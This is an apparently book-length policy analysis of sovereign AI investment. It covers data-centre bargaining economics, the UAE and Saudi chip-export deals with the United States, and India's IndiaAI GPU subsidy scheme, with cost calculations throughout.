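Chips become less useful while a government and a company argue about tax, but copper in a mine does not. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier cost $4.4 billion, of which $3 billion went on hardware. If the hardware loses its value evenly over four years and the rest over fifteen, a government that seized the site after four years would get about $1 billion of buildings and power equipment but no useful chips.

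A government that seized a data centre would have to buy replacement chips from the same few foreign suppliers, often with an American export licence. The Gulf states, whose chip deals depend on such licences, face this constraint on a much larger scale. The government would not get the operator's models either, because the company could cut off access remotely. In 2025, for example, Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to one of its cloud services.

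Data centre buildings also become outdated. Recent AI equipment uses much more electricity than older servers and needs liquid cooling, so older data centres may need major upgrades before they can house it (Clancy and Naugle, 2026, *AI Sovereignty*).

Vernon's theory therefore fits only part of the time. Just after the operator installs new chips, it has the most to lose and the government's bargaining position is strongest. That position weakens over the next few years as the chips lose value. When they need replacing, the operator can spend the next $3 billion in another country, which puts the two sides almost back where they started. But leaving would still mean giving up the building and its grid connection. Where grid connections are scarce, the operator might accept a modest tax rise to keep its own.

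A government that owns its data centre has the same problem with its own option. Suppose the data centre in the table raises the government's option from 10 to 30 in its first year, and the option then falls by 5 a year as the chips age. If the government renegotiates with its foreign supplier every year, the data centre improves its terms by 10 in the first year, then by 7.5, 5 and 2.5, for a total of 25 over four years. The total would be 40 if the option stayed at 30.

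Clancy and Naugle instead measure a country's national power in AI partly by its total computing capacity, in zettaFLOPS (a thousand billion billion calculations per second), and partly by how many frontier models it can field. They define sovereignty as the share of these that the country itself controls. By that measure, any new cluster of chips helps. This makes sense for a military contest between the United States and China, where capacity may decide who wins. It is much less useful for a country like Indonesia, whose share of the world's total will be tiny whatever it buys. Clancy and Naugle themselves compare AI with air forces, and say that a country that cannot design and build its own aircraft will always rely on a foreign partner.

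### How far the comparison with oil goes

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has described data as a kind of natural resource that countries should not send abroad for others to refine and sell back to them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison against the firms that now sell sovereign AI. It likens them to the American and British companies that ran oil production in the Middle East before governments there nationalised it.

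When it was American-owned, Aramco described its business as a partnership that would modernise Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia's blog posts on sovereign AI use similar language. The similarity in how the companies train workers matters more for bargaining. Oil companies trained local workers to operate their machines but did most of the engineering and research elsewhere, so the producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalisation. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and its guide to building sovereign models prominently features its own NeMo software. NeMo is open source, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. Developers who know only one vendor's tools do little to help their government leave that vendor.

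In Iran, the company that later became BP answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which kept the argument on how to divide the money rather than on who controlled the oil. In the 1970s, new contracts gave many producing countries formal ownership, but governments that could not scrutinise the companies' operations had little real authority over them. The partners in OpenAI's national data centres are in a similar position because they cannot inspect its models.

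But Yew and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies come to sell something the host lacks, whereas the oil companies came to buy something it already had. An oil state that turned a company away still had its oil and could sell it later, or to someone else. A government that turns away an AI company still has its land and electricity, but many other countries can offer those too. The oil-producing states also coordinated their output in 1973, while countries that want to host data centres compete with one another. Countries that mine nickel or rare earths look more like the old oil states.

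Oil is no longer a good source of this kind of power. Farrell and Newman use it as their example of a market with too many sellers for anyone to control, and the market for advanced AI chips is not like that. Yew and colleagues get most of their information about the AI companies from the companies' own blogs and marketing, so they offer better evidence of how vendors describe these deals than of what the contracts contain.

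One practical suggestion is to measure how much local skill a project builds. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers partly on how many Saudis they train, how much research they do in the kingdom and how much they pay Saudi staff. A ministry buying an AI system could ask its vendor for similar figures, and ask whether the ministry's staff could run the system on another provider's hardware.

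### Questions for a finance ministry

Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, has three questions for a finance ministry to ask before it approves an AI budget:

- Which stated national objective does the capability serve, and through what chain of steps?
- How much bargaining power does it generate, and can the country use it?
- What would the same money produce in its next-best use, inside or outside AI?

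The ministry should pay for a domestic capability only if the bargaining power it brings towards a defined goal is worth more than the next-best use of the money. Otherwise it should share the cost with neighbouring countries or buy from the market under contracts it can leave.

Christoph applies this test to Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained with more than 10 million GPU-hours of public computing time. They released it openly in September 2025, so anyone can download it and Switzerland has nothing to withhold. Christoph would put it in the research budget instead of the sovereignty budget. Cheap contract clauses do better on the test, such as a right to move data and models to another vendor, or places for the government's own engineers on the supplier's training courses.

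The second question is the hardest to answer because a ministry rarely knows what a foreign firm would earn elsewhere, and the firm has good reason to exaggerate it. A ministry that wants a data centre can also exaggerate its own bargaining power, since nobody can check the claim. To answer the first and third questions, the ministry must at least state what the project is for and what else the money could have bought.

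Ministers can also reply that nobody knows how AI will develop over the next ten years, so some capacity is worth having in case it matters. Christoph accepts that a strict test would have rejected some investments that later proved worthwhile. He compares such spending to a financial option, a small payment now for the right to act later, but notes that an option costs money and expires.

The example in the table can put a rough number on this. The data centre that raises the government's option from 10 to 30 is worth 10 if the foreign supplier makes a deal. If the supplier pulls out, or its government stops it from selling, the country has to live on its own option, and the data centre is worth the full 20. With a probability p of being cut off, its expected value is

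10(1 − p) + 20p = 10 + 10p.

If it costs 12, the ministry breaks even only when it expects a one-in-five chance of a cut-off. If it costs more than 20, no probability is high enough. A sudden cut-off during a war or a trade dispute could do more harm than this calculation includes, because a country would have no time to find another supplier. That would justify paying more.

The option that chips provide lasts only a few years before the government has to buy new ones. Christoph advises governments to make small investments in stages, each with a limited loss and a date on which the government must renew it or shut it down. Trained engineers and a tested plan for changing suppliers cost less to maintain and need no export licence, though engineers can emigrate.

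## What did the Gulf states gain from their chip and data centre deals with the United States?

The Gulf states had more to offer the United States than most governments that want AI capacity because they had huge sums to invest, cheap energy and close military ties with it. The UAE has gained the most in return, including the right to import American AI chips without a licence. But for G42, its national AI company, that right expires in April 2027 unless Washington extends it, and American officials expect the company to become American by then.

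### A campus in Abu Dhabi

The Biden administration had planned to cap the number of advanced chips that countries such as the UAE could buy. The Trump administration dropped that plan, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 May 2025, just before the president visited the Gulf. Two days later, Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The National (2025) reported that Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation estimated the campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then.

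G42 is building the campus, and the first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it announced with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In October 2025 G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). According to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 megawatts by December, and the target for completing them was the third quarter of 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a larger figure of 500 megawatts for 2026.

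Most of this computing capacity is for American companies. The Commerce Department said it was reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, so the site could serve customers in India and much of Africa. According to Converge Digest, G42 puts up the buildings at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster.

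The two governments also discussed a draft deal that would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025). If the campus followed the same split, G42 would have about 1 gigawatt and the American companies 4. Even 1 gigawatt is ten times the capacity of the Indian data centre costed earlier, and few governments outside the United States and China can expect as much.

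For the other four-fifths, the UAE is in effect a landlord. G42 can earn money from the buildings and local power companies can sell the electricity, while the American firms keep the customers and any profit from the computing. The Commerce Department's announcement does not specify any rent or division of profits, so it is impossible to say how much the UAE will earn from this arrangement.

### Investment in the other direction

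In return, the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, with AI at the centre. The pledge includes a commitment to match investment in its own AI infrastructure with investment in American data centres. The UAE reaffirmed this commitment in July 2026, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Emirati trade minister said that month that the country was ahead of schedule.

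Much of the AI money goes through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX has raised $49 billion through an AI fund and aims for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. It also holds 15% of TikTok's American business.

The pledge costs the UAE much less than $1.4 trillion, because the country will own what it buys. The cost is the difference between the return on these investments and the return the same money would have earned elsewhere. If the American investments earned one percentage point less, the UAE would forgo $14 billion a year once it had invested the full $1.4 trillion. If they earned the same, it would give up only some freedom to choose where to invest. The matching investments may even be the more profitable half of the deal, since they give the UAE a share of the income from American data centres without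 the risk of running data centres in the Gulf.

A poorer country could not copy this. Brazil's pension funds, for example, can buy Nvidia shares, but they could not afford a purchase large enough to persuade the US government to change an export rule.

### 35,000 chips each

The deals did not bring chips quickly, because older rules still required American approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and officials in several departments had doubts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Reuters put the value of 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, in a report carried by the American radio station KFGO.

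That is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an article in Just Security, an American online journal of law and foreign policy. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, and its licence covered about 6% of that total. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment pledges, and deliveries took months more. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch had arrived but did not say how many chips it contained.

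The licences required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department said it would monitor. The department did not publish the details, but G42's other commitments give a good idea of what American officials wanted.

American officials worried mainly about China. G42 had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and American intelligence agencies suspected it of passing technology to China. In 2024 G42 removed the Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed an agreement, developed with both governments, that set binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. It also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

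By February 2026 G42 had agreed to go further and build what it calls a common operating picture, a system that uses cryptography to track the work done on its chips so that American officials can check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it voluntary and "unprecedented", and suggested that other countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, might adopt it.

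The monitoring should make some kinds of cheating harder, since a Chinese company could not log in under its own name. But a record of which customer ran which job does not show who is behind the customer, so someone still has to investigate. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* also objects that G42 is helping to write standards for its own inspection. It cites reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm rather than divesting them as it had promised. Helberg told Congress that, as far as he knew after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties with China.

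### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into a much more favourable country group under its export law. The UAE had been in groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and is now in A:5 with many of America's closest allies. The main benefit of A:5 is the Strategic Trade Authorization, which lets exporters ship military and other sensitive goods without applying for a licence each time.

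The bureau kept its licence requirement for the most advanced AI chips in place for the UAE but exempted a list of approved buyers, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The buyer who receives the chips and everyone who uses them must be on the list. Leaving D:4 would otherwise have freed the whole of the UAE from the requirement, because the bureau currently enforces it only on exports to certain D groups and to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes.

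| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but the bureau intends to review its applications favourably | No | – |
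| Any other company | No | No | – |

An ordinary Emirati start-up therefore still needs a licence to import advanced chips, while a similar company in a country outside the D groups currently does not. State-owned companies and government contractors do not count as government agencies. A company can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

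The expiry date affects only G42 and Core42. If they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply like anyone else to keep their status. The rule does not define a US company, so Washington can decide later how much American ownership is enough. Even if a company meets the condition, its approval lapses on that date unless the bureau issues a notice.

The rule gave G42 only 270 days, though it sets no limit on how many chips the company can buy in that time. Before the war with Iran, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, according to Just Security. G42 could order chips for buildings that are nearly ready, but a lender financing a site that will open in 2028 cannot know whether G42 will be able to fill it with chips. The rule does not require G42 to return chips it already has, so the deadline mainly threatens its expansion and,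 a few years later, its ability to replace old chips.

### Who will own G42?

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were considering setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment, and Bloomberg's sources said it had made no final decision. Two days earlier, according to an article on Century.ae from AGBI, a Gulf business publication, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was also discussing raising billions of dollars from outside investors. The most recent public reports, from that month, still describe the sale as exploratory.

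G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. But its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala also owns part of it. A majority sale would raise a lot of money that the UAE could invest elsewhere, but the country would give up control of the company that runs its main AI projects at home and represents it abroad, including through the supercomputer G42 has agreed to set up in India.

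A sale could also bring G42 under the CLOUD Act, exposing the data of Emirati ministries that use its cloud to the same legal risk that other governments are paying for sovereign clouds to avoid. The UAE might prevent this by selling the computing business and keeping the government work in a separate company, but the new company would need its own approval to use advanced chips.

### The war with Iran

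The campus was under construction when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone landing nearby damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Fortune (2026) reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. The Guard also threatened the Stargate campus in a video.

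In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Iran claimed to have destroyed the company's main data hub there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, each a separate group of data centres. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Most customers had moved to other regions by copying their data or restoring backups, and Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment.

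These were ordinary cloud data centres, and satellite images suggested in July that work at Stargate UAE was continuing. But the war has raised the cost of building anything similar. Just Security's article tries to estimate by how much, using a model of data centre costs that two of its writers had published. It assumes that the war

- delays construction by six months,
- adds 10% to construction costs other than computing equipment, because of disrupted shipping, and
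- requires war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital cost every year.

Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in the United States. Before the war, costs in the two countries were about the same, and building took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. A six-month delay would raise the UAE's build time to about 28 months.

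The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier shows how large each item might be. It costs $4.4 billion, and the shipping disruption would add $140 million to the $1.4 billion that is not computing equipment. War insurance would cost $22 million a year. The delay would postpone half a year's profit, worth about $775 million at $10 per GPU-hour and $175 million at $5. An operator could reduce that loss by ordering its chips later, so that they did not lose value in a warehouse.

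Just Security calls its assumptions relatively conservative, but its insurance figure of 0.5% a year looks low for a site within range of Iranian missiles. At that rate, an insurer would break even only if it lost, on average, no more than one data centre in two hundred a year. In 2026 Amazon lost the use of its whole Bahrain cloud region and part of its UAE one. A lasting peace would lower the premium and might restore the UAE's speed advantage, but investors in a building with a fifteen-year life will take the strikes into account for some time.

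The war has also made it harder to keep skilled workers. By one estimate, only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. Most of the UAE's specialists could leave fairly easily. Despite its wealth, the UAE therefore faces the same shortage of local skills that keeps many poorer countries dependent on foreign firms.

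### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia announced plans on a similar scale but has received much less. On the day of the November licences, Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, it also announced a data centre of about 500 megawatts, with Elon Musk's company xAI as the first customer, and a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, for chips that could need up to a gigawatt of power by 2030. All the Nvidia chips Humain is licensed to buy would fill only about a fifth of the xAI site.

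Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly run on them. In May 2026 its executives went on a popular Saudi podcast and gave few details of what they would build, which drew some mockery online. AGBI reported in September that the company was considering a stock market listing, but its plans were at an early stage.

The July rule did nothing for Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs a licence for each purchase. Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expects both to ask for the same treatment. Even before the war, Saudi officials had started to talk more about AI applications than about training new models. The state oil company Aramco, for example, is working with IBM on AI for industry.

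Qatari companies also signed deals with American technology firms during Trump's visit in 2025, and the telecoms company Ooredoo has bought an Nvidia AI factory. But the Commerce Department's November announcement covered only G42 and Humain, and the July rule applies only to the UAE. Qatar has the smallest visible gain of the three, but it has faced no public demand to sell a national company.

### Did Washington get anything in return?

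According to an article in Just Security, the United States gave away far too much in July, while the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. Washington had used licences to limit Chinese access to Emirati data centres over the internet, and licence-free sales remove those limits. They also leave American officials with less power to check whether a data centre is protecting the parameters of an advanced American model from theft. The article describes control over computing capacity as one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets and calls the UAE's success "a remarkable victory".

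Some critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests influenced US decisions on the UAE. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for a reported half a billion dollars. Senate Banking Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the November chip licences, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, there has been no finding of improper conduct. The timing alone proves little, since Humain got a licence for the same number of chips on the same day as G42. But if personal ties did matter, other countries can learn little from the UAE's success, and a new administration might reverse it.

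The Commerce Department justified the July rule by citing the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to the Wall Street Journal, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began. The UAE's help in the war seems to have got it better access to chips. Some observers had expected the AI deals to improve the Gulf's security by giving the United States a reason to defend it, but American data centres did not deter Iran, which chose them as targets.

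TNW argues that the United States demanded a great deal of control in return for chips. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment, then let American officials monitor its data centres, and each time received only temporary permission to buy chips. It may now have to sell a majority stake. On this reading, only American ownership would free the company from having to keep renewing that permission, and other countries' national AI companies may eventually face the same demand.

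The text of the rule supports TNW's account of G42's approval and Just Security's account of almost everything else. G42's approval is short-term and depends on a condition that Washington can interpret as it likes. The Emirati government's approval has no end date, covers its armed forces, and comes with no published requirement to install G42's monitoring system. The general American bans on certain uses and users still apply to everyone on the list, but they are harder to enforce without the reports that licences required.

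### The bargaining test

The earlier formula for the government's share of a deal is equivalent to G = ½(V + g − f), where V is the deal's total value and g and f are the outside options of the government and the other side. In these deals the other side is both the firms and the American government, because it decides who may buy chips.

When G42 gave up Huawei equipment, it weakened its alternative to a deal with the United States. It also made the deal more valuable to Washington, which would otherwise have refused to sell it advanced chips. By the formula, a concession like this is worth making if V rises by more than g falls. This one probably was, since Chinese chips were a much poorer basis for a 5-gigawatt campus. But it left the UAE with a weaker alternative in every later negotiation. Al Otaiba has since declared that the UAE is "all in on American tech" and is "not hedging", which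 helps win trust but weakens the country's position when negotiating price.

Once the war made Washington need the UAE's help, refusing the country would have hurt the United States more, so f fell and the UAE's share rose. The UAE's bargaining power came from its money and military usefulness, which it had before it spent anything on AI. Its chips and half-built campus contributed little. Indonesia or Brazil could buy as many chips and get none of the same treatment.

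The April 2027 deadline will show how much of that power remains. If the two sides cannot agree, OpenAI, Oracle and the other American companies on the list can keep importing chips for Abu Dhabi, as long as G42 neither receives nor uses them. The UAE could respond by slowing its investments in the United States. It could also import chips directly for its ministries and armed forces, although G42 would need approval to use those chips as well.

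MGX may be starting to build an alternative it can use in later negotiations. It has put more money into a data centre near Paris whose main customer will be Mistral, and Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing company. Both investments would still have value if relations with Washington worsened, but the Paris data centre will not help G42 by April.

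## What have public computing programmes in India, Brazil and elsewhere delivered?

Governments without the wealth of the Gulf states have to pay for computing capacity out of ordinary budgets. India has gone furthest, persuading private companies to offer more than 45,000 GPUs to local researchers and start-ups at low prices. But early in 2026 users were running only about a fifth of the GPUs that suppliers had committed, and by October officials wanted the suppliers to look for customers abroad.

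### How the IndiaAI scheme works

The IndiaAI Mission began in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.2 billion. (A crore is 10 million. Dollar figures for India here use a rate of ₹87 to the dollar.) The largest share, ₹4,563 crore or 44%, is for computing, according to a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025). (The Rajya Sabha is the upper house of parliament.)

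The government asks Indian cloud and data centre companies to offer GPUs they own or will buy, rather than buying most of the chips itself. Each company bids an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid, known as L1, becomes the price for that type, and other companies can join by matching it. In the first round, bidders offered 18,693 GPUs and agreed to supply 14,517 of them at L1 rates, according to a March answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). The average price was about ₹115 an hour.

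A user then registers on an online portal, uploads proof of eligibility and submits a project proposal listing the computing it needs. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, describes two routes. Senior researchers can get up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours automatically if they pay the full L1 price and the chips are available. Students, junior researchers and start-ups need an approved institution to vouch for them. Anyone who wants more time or any subsidy needs approval from a government committee, which judges the project's clarity, national importance, social benefit and team. The committee can pay up to 40% of the cost.

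The first column of prices below comes from the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), a government release. The last column takes off the full 40%.

| Chip | L1 price per hour, on demand | In dollars | User pays after full subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹45 | $0.52 | ₹27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹58 | $0.66 | ₹35 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | $1.56 | ₹82 |
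| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹153 | $1.76 | ₹92 |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | $1.93 | ₹101 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | $3.71 | ₹194 |

Ministers usually quote a price of about ₹65 an hour. That is close to what a user would pay at the average L1 price with the full subsidy (₹69), but the chips that developers use to train large models cost more. They are still cheap. The Centre for Society and Policy found that international cloud companies charged $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for an A100, more than twice the L1 price even before the subsidy. (Amazon's cloud division, one of the companies that the scheme undercuts, helped to fund the study.)

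### Onboarded, installed, assigned, used

The Indian government's original target was 10,000 GPUs. It had 34,333 by May 2025 and 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency. The Press Information Bureau's *सेमीकंडक्टर और एआई क्रांति* (2026), a Hindi briefing on chips and AI, gives the newest official figure, more than 45,000 by June 2026. In February 2026 the IT minister said that 20,000 more GPUs would arrive within weeks, according to the Bureau's *भारत का एआई गौरव* (2026), but only about 7,000 had arrived four months later.

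These totals count GPUs that companies have agreed to supply, which officials call "onboarded", whether or not the companies have installed them yet. In June 2025, when the official total was 34,333, suppliers had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

Even fewer are in use. *The Economic Times* reported on a letter to suppliers from IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission. According to a summary on veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official papers on the mission, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22%). telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) also put the share in use at one-fifth.

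*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore, gives a higher count of 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000. This is also 38% of the total, which suggests that the count includes all GPUs assigned to users, whether or not they were running anything.

The mission has spent little for the same reason. The government pays only part of the cost of the time that approved users take, so adding a GPU to the list costs the treasury almost nothing. The mission spent ₹19 crore in the year to March 2025, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the next year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027. Even if the mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will have used about 18% of its five-year budget after three years.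 By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the five-year budget.

### Where the GPU-hours went

In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, with a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so 38,000 GPUs could supply

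38,000 × 8,760 ≈ 333 million GPU-hours a year.

The official total is less than 3% of that. But it cannot include everything, because a single company received more.

Sarvam, a start-up in Bangalore, won the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months to train language models. That comes to about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The project cost ₹246.71 crore, of which the subsidy was ₹98.68 crore, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Dividing each sum by the hours gives

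- a full price of ₹138 an hour, close to the L1 price for an H100, and
- a subsidy of ₹55 an hour, which is 40% of it.

The ₹55 is therefore the government's share of the price. If Sarvam paid the rest itself, it paid about ₹83 an hour.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the 9.3 million hours cover only ordinary applications, not the companies that the government chose to build national models. Outlook Business reported that these companies had a separate track with a subsidy of up to 100%, while other users stayed on 40%. The total also looks too low to cover all use, because the 7,418 GPUs that users were running would get through 9.3 million hours in 52 days, and the portal has been open since March 2025.

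Takshashila found that more than 85% of about ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies had gone to model builders by February 2026. It described this money as disbursed, but IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore in total by then, so a large part of the ₹1,100 crore must have been promised but not yet paid.

In September 2025 the government promised the largest award, ₹989 crore, to BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay. An earlier grant of ₹235 crore came from a different programme. If BharatGen spent all of the ₹989 crore on H100 time at Sarvam's full price, it could buy about 72 million GPU-hours. Together with Sarvam's 18 million and the official 9.3 million, that makes about 99 million, or 30% of what 38,000 GPUs could supply in a year. BharatGen will presumably spend some of its award on staff and data, and spread its computing over more than one year, but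 the total leaves out the other companies among the 20 whose model proposals the government has selected.

The scheme has mainly funded a small group of model developers. Few of them could have trained models at this scale without the subsidy, though their models may not be good enough to replace foreign ones. The scheme has reached far fewer of the ordinary users it was also meant for. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78, start-ups and small firms 76, and universities and researchers 27.

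### Why cheap GPUs stand idle

Several things seem to be stopping India from using its 38,000 cheap GPUs, despite its population of 1.4 billion and its large software industry.

The first is money, since a start-up that wants 50 H100 chips for a month would pay about ₹29 lakh (₹2.9 million, or $34,000) even with the full subsidy and the lower price for a month's contract. telecomlive lists users' finances among the causes of low use, along with slow allocation and the time suppliers take to install the chips. The same start-up would also have to wait for committee approval, because it would need 36,500 GPU-hours, seven times the limit for automatic approval.

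Some of the rules suit training better than running a product. Abhijeet Kate of the consulting firm digiCloud Solutions told Singh (2026, *India's AI compute race*) that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs wanted them to run finished models for customers (inference). A chatbot company needs chips every day at a predictable price. Kate complained of short contracts and a seven-day cap on leases, which he said was a risk even for fine-tuning.

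Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, made nearly the opposite complaint. He said that many of the available GPUs were better suited to inference than to training the largest models, and that developers of such models needed commitments of several years. He also pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older state supercomputer with several hundred Nvidia chips. Both complaints can be true, because the portal has chips that suit inference users but does not offer them on suitable terms.

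Takshashila proposes giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that meets common technical standards. In return, users would have to publish the models and datasets they made. This would remove much of the delay, because users would get access at once through the usual commercial services. It might also send public money to Amazon or Microsoft, whose services have better tools, and so do less to support Indian suppliers. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY India would instead concentrate the chips on a few strong developers, because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. The allocation of subsidies is already close to what he recommends.

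Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government should spend much less on computing, because computing power gets cheaper every year without India's help, whereas nobody else will collect good data in India's languages. The mission's budget for datasets is ₹200 crore, less than a twentieth of its computing budget. His argument is strongest for the thousands of unused GPUs and weaker for Sarvam and BharatGen, which needed chips at the same time as the data and could not wait for prices to fall.

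### Paying for five years in advance

In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government would encourage suppliers to sell computing time worldwide at commercial prices, as they had requested, until Indian demand picked up. They may not sell abroad at the L1 price.

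Exports could bring in income that the mission did not plan for. Any profit would go to the suppliers, which are mostly Indian companies such as Tata Communications, Jio Platforms and Yotta. But they would compete with American cloud companies and the new data centres in the Gulf. They could charge foreign buyers more than the ₹153 an hour that an H100 costs in India, though buyers in Europe or the United States would also consider reliability and the distance the data must travel.

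The government has also changed the terms for the latest bidding round, which is meant to add 10,000 GPUs. It will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out to users as they apply. A second official told Business Standard that this would ensure the right valuation for the GPUs and help suppliers attract investors.

This moves the main risk from the companies to the state. Until now, if nobody used a GPU, the company that owned it lost money. If the government buys every hour of 10,000 GPUs for five years, it will pay for

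10,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 438 million GPU-hours.

At ₹115 an hour, the average L1 price in earlier rounds, the bill would be ₹5,037 crore, more than the mission's entire computing budget. Cheaper chips or a discount for long contracts could halve it. In the May 2025 price list, for example, AMD's MI325X cost ₹169 an hour on demand and ₹85.50 on a one-year contract. The government would also recover some of the money from users. If users took every hour and paid 60% of the price, the net cost would fall to about ₹2,000 crore. If they took only 22% of the hours, as they did in early 2026, it would be about ₹4,400 crore.

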